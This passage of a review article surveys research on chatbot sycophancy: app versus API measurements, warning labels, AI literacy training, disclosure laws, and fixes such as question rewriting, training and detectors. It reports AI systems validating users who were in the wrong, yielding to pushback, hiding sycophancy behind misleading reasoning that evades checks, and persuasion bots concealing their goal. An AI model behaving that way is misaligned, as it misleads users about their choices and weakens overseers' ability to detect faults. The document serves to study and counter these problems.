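Most people use chatbots through an app or website, but researchers usually test them through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model directly. The two can behave differently because companies add hidden instructions, memory and other features to their apps. Klem and Peters compared the two using ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They collected the app replies in April and May 2026.

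The researchers sent each chatbot 1,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. They used GPT-4o to check whether each reply validated the author, softened its criticism or accepted the author's framing of the situation. They also sent 1,000 pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides and counted how often a chatbot cleared both people of blame. The table gives percentages for the app, with those for the API in brackets.

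| Behaviour | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 96 (96) | 93 (82) | 89 (74) | 90 (89) |
| Softened its criticism | 92 (75) | 64 (33) | 61 (39) | 46 (40) |
| Accepted the user's framing | 93 (63) | 60 (45) | 59 (63) | 63 (62) |
| Cleared both sides of blame | 45 (20) | 38 (22) | 21 (11) | 43 (82) |

The app was significantly more sycophantic than the API in 11 of the 16 comparisons and significantly less so in two. In the comparison with the biggest difference, the app was less sycophantic, with DeepSeek clearing both sides about half as often in its app as through its API. Klem and Peters suspect that instructions to be warm and supportive partly explain why the apps were usually more sycophantic, but they can't confirm this from their study.

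The first three rows probably make the chatbots look worse than they are. In a sample of 100 replies, GPT-4o classified 53 per cent as accepting the user's framing, while two human annotators classified 31 and 36 per cent that way. GPT-4o also identified validation and softened criticism more often than the annotators did. Validating someone's feelings can also be appropriate even if they were in the wrong.

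The last row is more reliable because it does not depend on a judge. It suggests that people who asked one of these apps about a quarrel in the spring of 2026 had a considerable chance of being told they were not at fault, even when most people thought they were. However, the chatbots could answer only with a verdict, so they could not express doubt or divide the blame. They have also changed since. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as the default on 5 May, before the study had finished.

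Developers' own figures can be much lower. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) used an automatic grader to check about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked for advice about their lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the conversations and so accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

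Differences in what the two studies counted can explain the gap between 25 per cent and the 93 per cent of replies in which Claude's app validated the user. Klem and Peters used only posts by people whom others had judged to be in the wrong, and counted any validation. Anthropic included people who may have been in the right, and its grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The grader was also another version of Claude, and the company checked only a small number of its results by hand.

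Anthropic also reports progress. It had its newer models continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have already said, but the result doesn't show that sycophancy halved in ordinary use.

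Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Difficult conversations may invite both pushback and sycophancy, and the users who pushed back were often defending their own view, not testing Claude's. But a user who argues with a chatbot to check whether its answer is honest may end up with a less honest one.

### Is subtler sycophancy harder to notice?

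People who noticed the April update would presumably find a milder version harder to spot, and some indirect evidence supports this. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, informed users took longer to recognise a moderately sycophantic chatbot than an extreme one. OpenAI's testers had trouble naming the problem even when it was severe.

In the study by Klem and Peters, agreement among the human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.36 for softened criticism, 0.56 for validation and 0.62 for accepting the user's framing. Agreement was lowest for softened criticism, as one might expect. But accepting a user's framing sounds at least as subtle as validating the user, and the annotators agreed on it slightly more. Unlike users, the annotators had written definitions to work from.

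A direct test would give people chatbots with several strengths of sycophancy, let them discuss their own problems, and ask them afterwards to tell the sycophantic chatbots from a balanced one. Naveed and Fain used mild and strong versions of the same chatbot but did not ask users whether the chatbot agreed too much. The study of replies graded from critical to "hyper-sycophantic" asked people to judge different strengths, but those people read prepared material. If people's ability to detect sycophancy fell steadily as it became milder, researchers could estimate how much a typical user would notice at the levels found in current apps.

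Companies could run such a test on a large scale, but outside researchers have limited access to real conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that these researchers must rely either on what companies publish, often to address their own questions, or on public datasets that may not reflect how most people use AI. Anthropic has let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude's usage data. But even complete transcripts would not show what users noticed and didn't mention, so researchers would still have to ask them.

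Surveys of the general public can reach people who never post on Reddit or press a thumbs button, provided the sample is representative, but what they measure depends heavily on the wording. "Do chatbots tend to agree with their users too much?" measures whether people have heard of the problem, perhaps from news coverage of GPT-4o. "Did the last chatbot you asked for advice agree with you too much?" comes closer to measuring detection, but nobody can check the answer without seeing the conversation. Someone could truthfully answer yes to the first question and still fail to notice sycophancy in their own conversation.

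## Tests of warning labels and user education

A warning label tells users about sycophancy while they are chatting. Ibrahim and colleagues tested three labels on people discussing a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. The more explicit labels made the chatbot seem slightly less trustworthy and objective. The paper's title says the labels did not change the chatbot's influence, but the results only partly support this.

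### Three banners

The researchers described four kinds of dispute, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and accepted only people who had experienced something very similar. Each of the 2,610 participants then discussed their conflict with GPT-4o for eight turns. The chatbot treated the user's behaviour as justified and had instructions not to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it.

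One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation. The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The impact banner repeated this warning and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The table shows how the other two changed people's answers compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

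| Measure | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Self-perceived rightness | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Repair intent | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The impact banner also lowered ratings of reply quality (−0.14). Neither banner significantly changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

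These effects are small. With a difference of 0.11, if one participant who saw no banner and one who saw the warning were picked at random, the first would rate the chatbot as more objective about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The evidence for the impact banner is also weaker than the reported *p*-values imply. An effect of 0.11 between two groups of about 650 people should give a *p*-value near 0.05, but the paper reports values between 0.010 and 0.012 for the three effects of that size.

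### What the results rule out

The impact banner made no meaningful difference to repair intent, by the threshold of 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues set in advance. The result for the sycophancy banner is inconclusive because its interval extends to an improvement of 0.17.

For self-perceived rightness, a lower score is an improvement. The intervals for the sycophancy and impact banners include improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment leaves open whether explicit warnings made people less sure they were right. The paper's abstract states that the labels did not "reliably" reduce sycophancy's influence, but its introduction omits that qualification.

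The improvements that remain possible could be worth having. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who used the sycophantic chatbot scored 0.49 points lower on repair intent than people who used the critical one. Assuming the ratings in the label experiment have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an improvement of 0.17 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point, or roughly half that difference. For self-perceived rightness, an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations would be 0.3 points, compared with a difference of 1.03 points in the live chats.

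The 0.49 points include whatever effect the critical chatbot's condemnation had, so they aren't evidence that a banner might remove half the harm. In the label experiment, everyone used a sycophantic chatbot and rated their conflict only after the conversation. Without a balanced chatbot or an earlier rating for comparison, nobody can calculate how much harm the chatbot did or what share a banner removed.

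The warnings may have had little harm to prevent. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, a single conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more. If approval alone barely changes people's judgments in one conversation, even an excellent warning would appear to have no effect.

Testing the banners with a balanced chatbot would also have shown whether they made people more discerning or just more suspicious, since general suspicion would have lowered that chatbot's ratings too.

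### Other warnings about sycophancy

Ye, Kraut and Rathje, who introduced the term "sycophancy blindness", report a similar pattern. According to a second-hand account, they tested a written warning on 940 people and a video on 650. In the pooled results, the warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.23 standard deviations but attitude change by only 0.04.

That would be a clearer gap than the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, where the sycophancy banner's effects on objectivity and self-perceived rightness differed by only 0.03. How firmly the result rules out a protective effect depends on the size of the groups. If half of the 1,590 people had a warning and half did not, the interval for attitude change would run from about −0.14 to +0.06, which just excludes a reduction of 0.15. Smaller groups would widen the interval, which might then include a reduction of that size.

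Ibrahim and colleagues also cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) as evidence that warning labels do not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Warnings have worked better against chatbots meant to change people's minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the other. The chatbot argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale.

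Some participants first read a short warning that chatbots can have motives besides accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate users, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Orchinik and Rand estimate that such warnings cut attitude change by 48 per cent, with an interval from 37 to 60 per cent.

The size of that reduction depends on how the results are combined. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning shifted by an average of 8.42 points, and the warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.06 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. This fraction is also inexact because the two averages weight the topics differently, but the warnings had a statistically significant effect under both methods of combining the results.

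People's trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. Ibrahim and colleagues found nearly the reverse, although their participants rated the chatbot they had used rather than AI in general.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label that only identifies a chatbot as AI with one that also reveals its goal. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the same label with the chatbot's instructions quoted, including the policy it would support and the instruction to hide its purpose.

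People moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with both the label and the instructions. Of those who saw the AI label, 97.8 per cent remembered it. They probably learnt nothing from it, because at least 98 per cent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI.

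Participants who saw the instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, by about half a standard deviation. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and said they had argued back more in their minds. The conversation influenced them less, so a warning can reduce influence as well as raise awareness.

The chatbots in both studies measurably changed people's opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so a disclosure had plenty of influence to reduce. Neither study included a balanced chatbot, so neither shows whether the warnings would also make people dismiss good information. Orchinik and Rand raise this problem and suggest testing their warning on chatbots that persuade people of something beneficial.

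### Why sycophancy may be harder to discount

A warning can cancel the effect of a chatbot's approval, but it can't replace the criticism an honest adviser would have offered. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure she was right to refuse her cousin a loan. She thinks the chatbot would certainly approve if she was right, and 30 per cent of the time if she was wrong. By Bayes' rule, its approval should make her 93 per cent sure.

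If a warning then convinces her that the chatbot approves of everybody, its approval is no longer evidence, and she should go back to being 80 per cent sure, but no lower. An honest adviser might have asked whether her cousin had ever refused to help her, and she might then have remembered the winter when he paid her rent, but a warning won't prompt that memory.

A user also has less desire to resist a chatbot that agrees with her. A warning gives her a welcome excuse to ignore a chatbot that argues against her politics, but if the chatbot defends her in a quarrel, taking the warning seriously means losing its support. Some evidence from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counts against this explanation. Their chatbot argued for a fixed policy, which some participants already supported, and they found no evidence that the disclosure affected supporters and opponents differently. However, they describe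 this analysis only for anger and arguing back, not for changes in opinion.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer a related explanation: labels affect how people judge a chatbot when they stop to evaluate it, while sycophancy may influence them by making them feel understood. This fits their finding that the banners did not reduce that feeling. But they did not test whether feeling understood made people think they were right, and other evidence suggests it may not be the main cause. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer tone did not make sycophantic replies more influential, and in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts changed people's views more than validation did.

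The reasons a chatbot gives may still persuade people who no longer trust it. If a chatbot points out that a man's sister had cancelled on him twice before, that remains true after he has decided the chatbot is biased. To correct for that bias, he would have to think of the arguments the chatbot left out. The instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed may have helped people do this, since those who saw them reported arguing back more. But the researchers measured arguing back after the change in attitudes, so they can't say one caused the other.

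Ibrahim and colleagues, citing the third-person effect, suggest that people may assume a general warning applies to somebody else. The wording of their banner makes this assumption easy, because a user who believes she was right can accept that the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong and still see no reason to doubt it in her own case.

In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, some participants read a general warning, and others were also told which way the chatbot would argue. The general warning alone reduced attitude change by 3.23 points and the combined warning by 3.50, but both intervals were about 7 points wide. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether more specific warnings work better.

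People may also misjudge how much a chatbot has influenced them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) examined sycophancy in spoken conversations with chatbots, some of which argued for a position. Sycophancy made those chatbots seem more aligned with the user. Measured opinion change differed, but people's ratings of how persuasive the chatbots were did not show a matching pattern. The paper interprets this as evidence that perceived and actual persuasion can differ. That is possible, but the lack of a significant pattern in the ratings is weak evidence for it.

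Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label could backfire by making people believe they understand the chatbot, which might lead them to rely on it more. To support this, they cite Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), among others. But Puppart and Aru found that students who had read about ChatGPT's workings and limitations accepted less of its advice.

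### Teaching people about chatbots

Puppart and Aru gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Before starting, 17 students read a short general introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 read the same introduction followed by an explanation of how ChatGPT works, the mistakes it makes and how to use it well. They spent about four minutes reading.

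| | Read the introduction only | Read the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant. With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of 13, so the teaching may still have reduced over-reliance. The increase in rejected correct answers was significant (*p* = 0.025).

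If accepted correct answers count as hits and accepted wrong answers as false alarms, the group averages give a sensitivity of about 0.73 for students who read only the introduction and 0.37 for those who read the full text. The lesson seems to have made students more reluctant to accept both good and bad advice. These rough figures give no evidence that it made them better at telling the two apart.

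The lesson was also mostly about factual errors. The closest it came to sycophancy was a tip that asking ChatGPT whether a text is well written may nudge it towards saying yes. Every student saw the same screenshots, so these couldn't be tailored to flatter anyone. The experiment shows what can happen when people learn that chatbots make mistakes, but not when they learn that a chatbot may agree with their own mistakes.

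Encouraging general distrust has not worked well elsewhere either. The German research centre TRR 318 describes an experiment by its members Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

Other teaching has had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a chatbot in a science task. Better regulation may include checking the chatbot's answers more carefully, but this does not necessarily help when the chatbot agrees with a student's mistake.

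Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about sycophancy directly. Their 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations. For each situation, participants made a ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and then made a final ranking. They did this for two situations before the training and two afterwards.

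Both groups watched a video explaining sycophancy. One group then learnt five general techniques for writing clear prompts. The other learnt to question the chatbot's agreement, with techniques such as leaving their own assumptions out of their questions, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

After the training, GPT-4o was less likely to repeat the second group's mistakes in exactly the same position in the ranking. Relative to the general group, the odds of this fell to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been (interval 0.09 to 0.73). But GPT-4o did not become less likely to include the mistaken items somewhere in its advice, and the second group's final rankings did not improve significantly more than the general group's.

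Even the reduction in copying is uncertain. On a related measure, GPT-4o's rankings of mistaken items had matched this group's rankings more closely before the training, so some of the later fall could be a return to normal after an unusual start. The paper's abstract says that the intervention improved the AI's advice, but the reported analyses show only a reduction in copying.

Both groups watched the video about sycophancy, so the experiment compares two ways of writing prompts and can't show whether knowing about sycophancy helps. Some of the copying may not have been sycophancy. Koyuturk and colleagues note that a language model may repeat items because they are prominent in the conversation, not because the user wants agreement. In that case, leaving one's own ranking out of the prompt is more useful than learning to distrust praise.

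These techniques also require more effort from users than a banner does. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel has to decide to ask for criticism, and someone who leaves out their own opinion gives up the chance to hear that it was correct. People who already distrust the chatbot may be willing to do this, but they need the training least.

### What disclosure laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, it requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The law does not specify exactly how companies must do this.

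The basic banner in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues and the AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both provided that information, but neither reduced the chatbot's influence. For the AI label, an equivalence test excluded any effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, less than a third of the 12.6-point shift without a label.

These findings don't justify abolishing such labels. Their immediate purpose is to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, and nearly everyone in these experiments already knew they were talking to a machine. A label could matter more to someone who receives messages from a stranger who seems human. But labels don't protect people from flattery, and regulators shouldn't rely on them for that.

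Some American measures more directly address the social and psychological effects of AI, especially on minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on features of AI companions considered unsafe for minors. They say that such measures assume warning labels can help users resist unwanted influence, and that recent proposals have focused on labels that identify the chatbot as AI. Their experiment doesn't support relying on that kind of label, but most of its participants were between 25 and 44, so it doesn't show how children would respond.

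Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that rules on chatbots should borrow from the European regulation on political advertising, which requires political advertisements to be labeled and to name their sponsors. Companies would then have to disclose a persuasive chatbot's purpose and instructions, as well as the fact that it is AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because a company could misreport its chatbot's purpose. Companies would also have a reason not to volunteer the information, since people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

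This approach would suit a chatbot whose operator had told it to agree with users, as researchers did in most of the experiments on sycophancy. It fits ordinary chatbots less well because much of their sycophancy comes from training, so a company could publish every instruction it had given its chatbot without revealing how often the chatbot takes the user's side.

A notice about how a chatbot behaved in tests might be more useful, though none of these trials tested one. When Klem and Peters tested the ChatGPT app in the spring of 2026, it cleared both people of blame in 45 per cent of conflicts. That figure would give a user some idea of how often the app would also have excused the person she was arguing with. She would still know much less than the informed user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. The figure would also need updating whenever the model changed, and people might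 stop noticing it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn could happen with their own disclosure.

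## Design changes that do not depend on the user noticing

Developers can change what a chatbot tells users, which could help even those who never suspect it of flattery. A warning leaves users to work out what an honest adviser would have told them. Researchers have proposed several ways to change chatbots' replies, but they have tested most of them only on the replies themselves, not with users.

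### Turning statements into questions

The café owner told her chatbot that she was going to cut her prices, when she could have asked whether a cut would pay. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference in wording affects sycophancy. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no clear answer, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", and had a language model turn each one into ten statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them, and two of these models then graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

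Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to statements scored higher, especially when the user sounded sure ("I am convinced that..."). The UK AI Security Institute, where the researchers work, reports the gap as 24 percentage points. On the 15-point grading scale that would be 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of only 1 across the study, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Part of the gap may also come from how sycophancy was measured, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the reply to agree with.

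Dubois and colleagues then tried three remedies on the statements. The simplest was an instruction to answer "without being sycophantic". In the second, the model rewrote the statement as a question before answering it. In the third, a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model received only the question and not the user's opinion. On the study's statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, responses scored 1.13 with no remedy, 0.51 with the instruction, 0.16 when the same model rewrote the statement and −0.55 when a separate model did.

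Telling a model not to be sycophantic can backfire. Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models for *SWAY* (2026) and found that this instruction made a Llama model agree more. Two Claude models overcorrected and became more likely to disagree with the user than they were without it.

Rewriting can remove important context. If a user writes, "My doctor says I can stop the tablets, and I think she's right," a careless rewrite might ask only whether people should stop taking their tablets, leaving out the doctor's advice. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could change what users meant, and that reducing sycophancy too aggressively could remove empathy where people need it. They tested single artificial messages and no users, so nobody knows yet whether rewriting leads people to better decisions.

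### Asking first and giving the other side

The chatbot could have asked the café owner what her ingredients cost, and then worked out that the price cut would lose her money. Rewriting her message would not have supplied that information. In a quarrel, the chatbot could ask what the other person would say happened. Dubois and colleagues mention clarifying questions, which others have explored, but none of the experiments on people described here tested them separately. Clarifying questions also slow the conversation, and a user who wants support can still answer selectively.

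The evidence is better for giving people information that doesn't depend on their opinion. In the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, random examples helped people find the rule. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a chatbot that presented several perspectives left people slightly more satisfied with their social lives than a validating one did.

The three-week study also suggests why a balanced chatbot might struggle to keep its users. The sycophantic chatbot weakened people's preference for advice from friends and family. A statistical analysis linked 59 per cent of this effect to feeling understood, 48 per cent to finding the conversations helpful and 34 per cent to feeling good. These shares overlap, since they total more than 100 per cent. Greater certainty did not explain the effect. People seem to have been drawn to the chatbot's sympathy, which a balanced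 chatbot could also offer.

Presenting both sides isn't always right, though. The man who wanted to pay off his student loan before his credit card needed a correction, and a balanced discussion would have made his plan look better than it was.

### Training models to stand firm

Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues trained models on artificial examples. The models then repeated users' opinions less often and stopped endorsing sums that were plainly wrong. The training worked best when the researchers removed examples with claims the model could not judge. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman changed the program that scores replies during training, subtracting points when they found internal signs that it was rewarding sycophancy.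 This reduced sycophancy in several open models.

A model that never changes its answer would do very well on many tests of sycophancy, but it would also ignore good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open models would keep right answers under pressure and correct wrong ones when given evidence. If a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one.

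Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer under pressure on 91 per cent of the fact-checking questions it had answered correctly. It corrected 80 per cent of its wrong answers after seeing a note. Ma and colleagues then trained it to resist pressure. On other questions from the same set, it changed correct answers under pressure 33 percentage points less often, but corrected its mistakes 54 points less often.

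Across four models and four sets of questions, this training made the model give in less in 12 of the 16 combinations, but in nine of those 12 it also made the model worse at using evidence. Some of these losses were small: on one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 3 points, and only when the user presented the note as a personal opinion.

The trade-off between resisting pressure and using evidence can be avoided. When Ma and colleagues trained models on both skills together, both improved in nine of the 16 combinations. On the fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 26 points less often after this training and used evidence about as well as before. However, the notes provided as evidence always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have scored perfectly on using evidence. A stricter test would include some misleading notes.

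Larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and the source's answer 27 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent.

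Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it barely distinguished between a trustworthy source and the user's unsupported opinion. If following the source counts as a hit and following the opinion counts as a false alarm, Opus 5 has a sensitivity of about 0.2 and Sonnet 5 about 1.3. This doesn't make Sonnet 5 more accurate, because half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. A model that followed every suggestion would be right half the time, as would one that ignored them all.

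Prompts that told the models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to follow trustworthy sources, even though the prompts never mentioned those sources. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy on factual questions is partly an excess of a useful tendency to change an answer in response to new information. In another of their tests, telling models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they followed a user's false belief, which is some evidence that the models weren't simply trying to please whoever was reading.

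### Automatic detectors

Software might detect sycophancy that users don't notice. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Bohan Jiang and colleagues tried to build a detector. They defined its target narrowly, as a model reversing a stable opinion only because the user states the opposite preference.

To collect examples, the researchers asked each of 17 models whether something was good or bad, 30 times per topic, and kept the topics on which the model gave the same verdict at least 80 per cent of the time. They then asked again with the user stating the opposite preference, and labelled the reply sycophantic if the verdict changed. This produced 290,460 labelled replies on 600 everyday topics. The share of replies that reversed the verdict ranged from 5 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 56 per cent for Mistral-7B.

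The detector received only the reply, without the user's message. Its score, called AUROC, is how often it rated a randomly chosen sycophantic reply higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The best detector averaged 70 per cent across five families of models and reached 88 per cent on the Mistral models, but every detector tested was close to guessing on GPT-5.6 Luna. Detectors also did worse on families they had not trained on. Pooling training data from nine open models gave 79 per cent on the GPT family, but that test used a different procedure, so the figure isn't comparable with the 70 per cent.

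The best detector classified 65 per cent of replies correctly when half of them were sycophantic. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often it flagged replies that weren't sycophantic. Suppose it misclassifies 35 per cent of both sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and monitors 1,000 replies of which 120 are sycophantic, about the rate for the GPT models. It would flag 78 of the 120 and 308 of the other 880, so about four out of five alerts would be false.

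The labels are also debatable. Whether it is good to eat lunch alone depends partly on whether you like it, so a model that considers your preference may be giving sensible advice. Reversals were most common on topics such as education (39 per cent) and relationships (32 per cent), and least common on the environment (7 per cent). Jiang and colleagues suggest that models defer to the user when a topic sounds personal. But they told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed clues that a detector could use in real conversations.

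One proposal is for a sycophancy detector to alert users, who might react much as they do to a warning label. A company could instead use the detector to make the chatbot redraft a flagged response before the user sees it. A false alarm would then use some extra computing time but wouldn't teach the user to ignore alerts.

A company can check for sycophancy using better evidence than the reply alone. It could send the question again without the user's opinion and see whether the verdict changes, which is essentially how Jiang and colleagues made their labels. It can also use the model's internal workings. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role that the user doesn't see. This role averaged 91 per cent on the same AUROC measure across five tests, including one of sycophancy,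 against 83 per cent for another model that read the transcript. The average also covers lying and cheating on coding tasks, so it isn't a detection rate for sycophancy, and no users took part.

Detection may get harder if models learn to argue better. Feng, Chen and colleagues, in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that models that reasoned before answering generally gave less sycophantic final answers, but in some cases the reasoning hid the sycophancy behind a misleading justification. Such replies would reassure a user who checks whether a chatbot gives reasons.

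### Showing a second reply

An app could show users two replies, one to their original message and one to a neutrally worded version of it. If the first reply praised the café owner's plan and the second showed that it would lose money, she would see the conflict without having to suspect anything. If a user asked about a quarrel, the app could also show what it would have told the other person. None of the experiments described here has tested either design on people.

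A second reply helps only if it avoids the first one's bias and the user prefers it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots, they chose the sycophantic one most often.

Changing the order might avoid that problem. The app could answer the neutral question first, then let the chatbot revise the answer if the user's message gave a reason to. The chatbot would revise its answer if the café owner mentioned a signed order for 300 extra cups a day, but not just because the owner believed the cut was a good idea. This would preserve useful updating if the chatbot could tell a reason from an opinion, a skill that Ma and colleagues found hard to train.

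### Warmth and encouragement

If a more honest chatbot seems unfriendly, making it warmer can undo some of the gain in honesty. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations with the replies rewritten in a warmer style. They then tested the models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

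Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models or conditions. When users stated a false belief, the warmer models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and when users also expressed emotion, the difference was 12 points. The warmer models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

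Training three of the models on colder replies didn't do the same damage, so the training process itself isn't the cause. But the warm style included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality. Some of the increase in sycophancy may therefore come from teaching the models to validate people, and a kind tone without validation might do less harm. The experiment didn't test validation and tone separately, and it didn't include users.

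Some people want encouragement and may benefit from it. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes work by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that questions whether sycophancy is always harmful. They distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, where a chatbot moves its answer towards what the user believes, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. For example, an unconfident new employee might do better with more reassurance and an experienced manager with less.

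That is a reasonable hypothesis about verbal sycophancy, but it is much harder to see how the new employee would benefit from a wrong number. The experiment is still under way, so no results support either claim yet. If people do turn out to need different amounts of reassurance, developers will still have to decide who sets the level, since someone who relies on a chatbot too much may be the most likely to ask for more flattery.

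### What ratings can tell a developer

In a survey cited by Naveed and Fain, people from several countries mentioned truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI. Developers can't tell from a user's rating whether a reply was truthful. The café owner could rate her chatbot's reply for clarity, politeness and speed, and say whether she would use it again, but she couldn't mark it down for leaving out the cost of ingredients because she didn't know it was missing.

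Users who don't notice a fault won't lower their ratings because of it, and if they also enjoy it, they will rate the faulty version higher. Collecting more ratings would measure that preference more precisely but wouldn't correct it.

Approval can also be a poor guide when no fault is involved. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred AI advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed what they did when their choices had real incentives. Advice didn't significantly change their confidence in their decisions either.

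On tasks with a right answer, developers can score the repaired code or the final decision, check whether users' beliefs became more accurate, and count how often users followed wrong advice. They should also check whether users' confidence matches their accuracy, since sycophancy can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

Personal conflicts need other measures. Repair intent is useful for comparing chatbots, but a higher score isn't always better, because someone who has left a violent partner may be right not to make amends. A developer could instead check whether the chatbot gives the same verdict whichever side tells the story. The developer could also ask users to explain the other person's complaint and have that person judge the explanation, or ask users a month later whether they regret what they did. Their answers would still be opinions, but by then they would know more about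 the consequences.

### A release test with both measures

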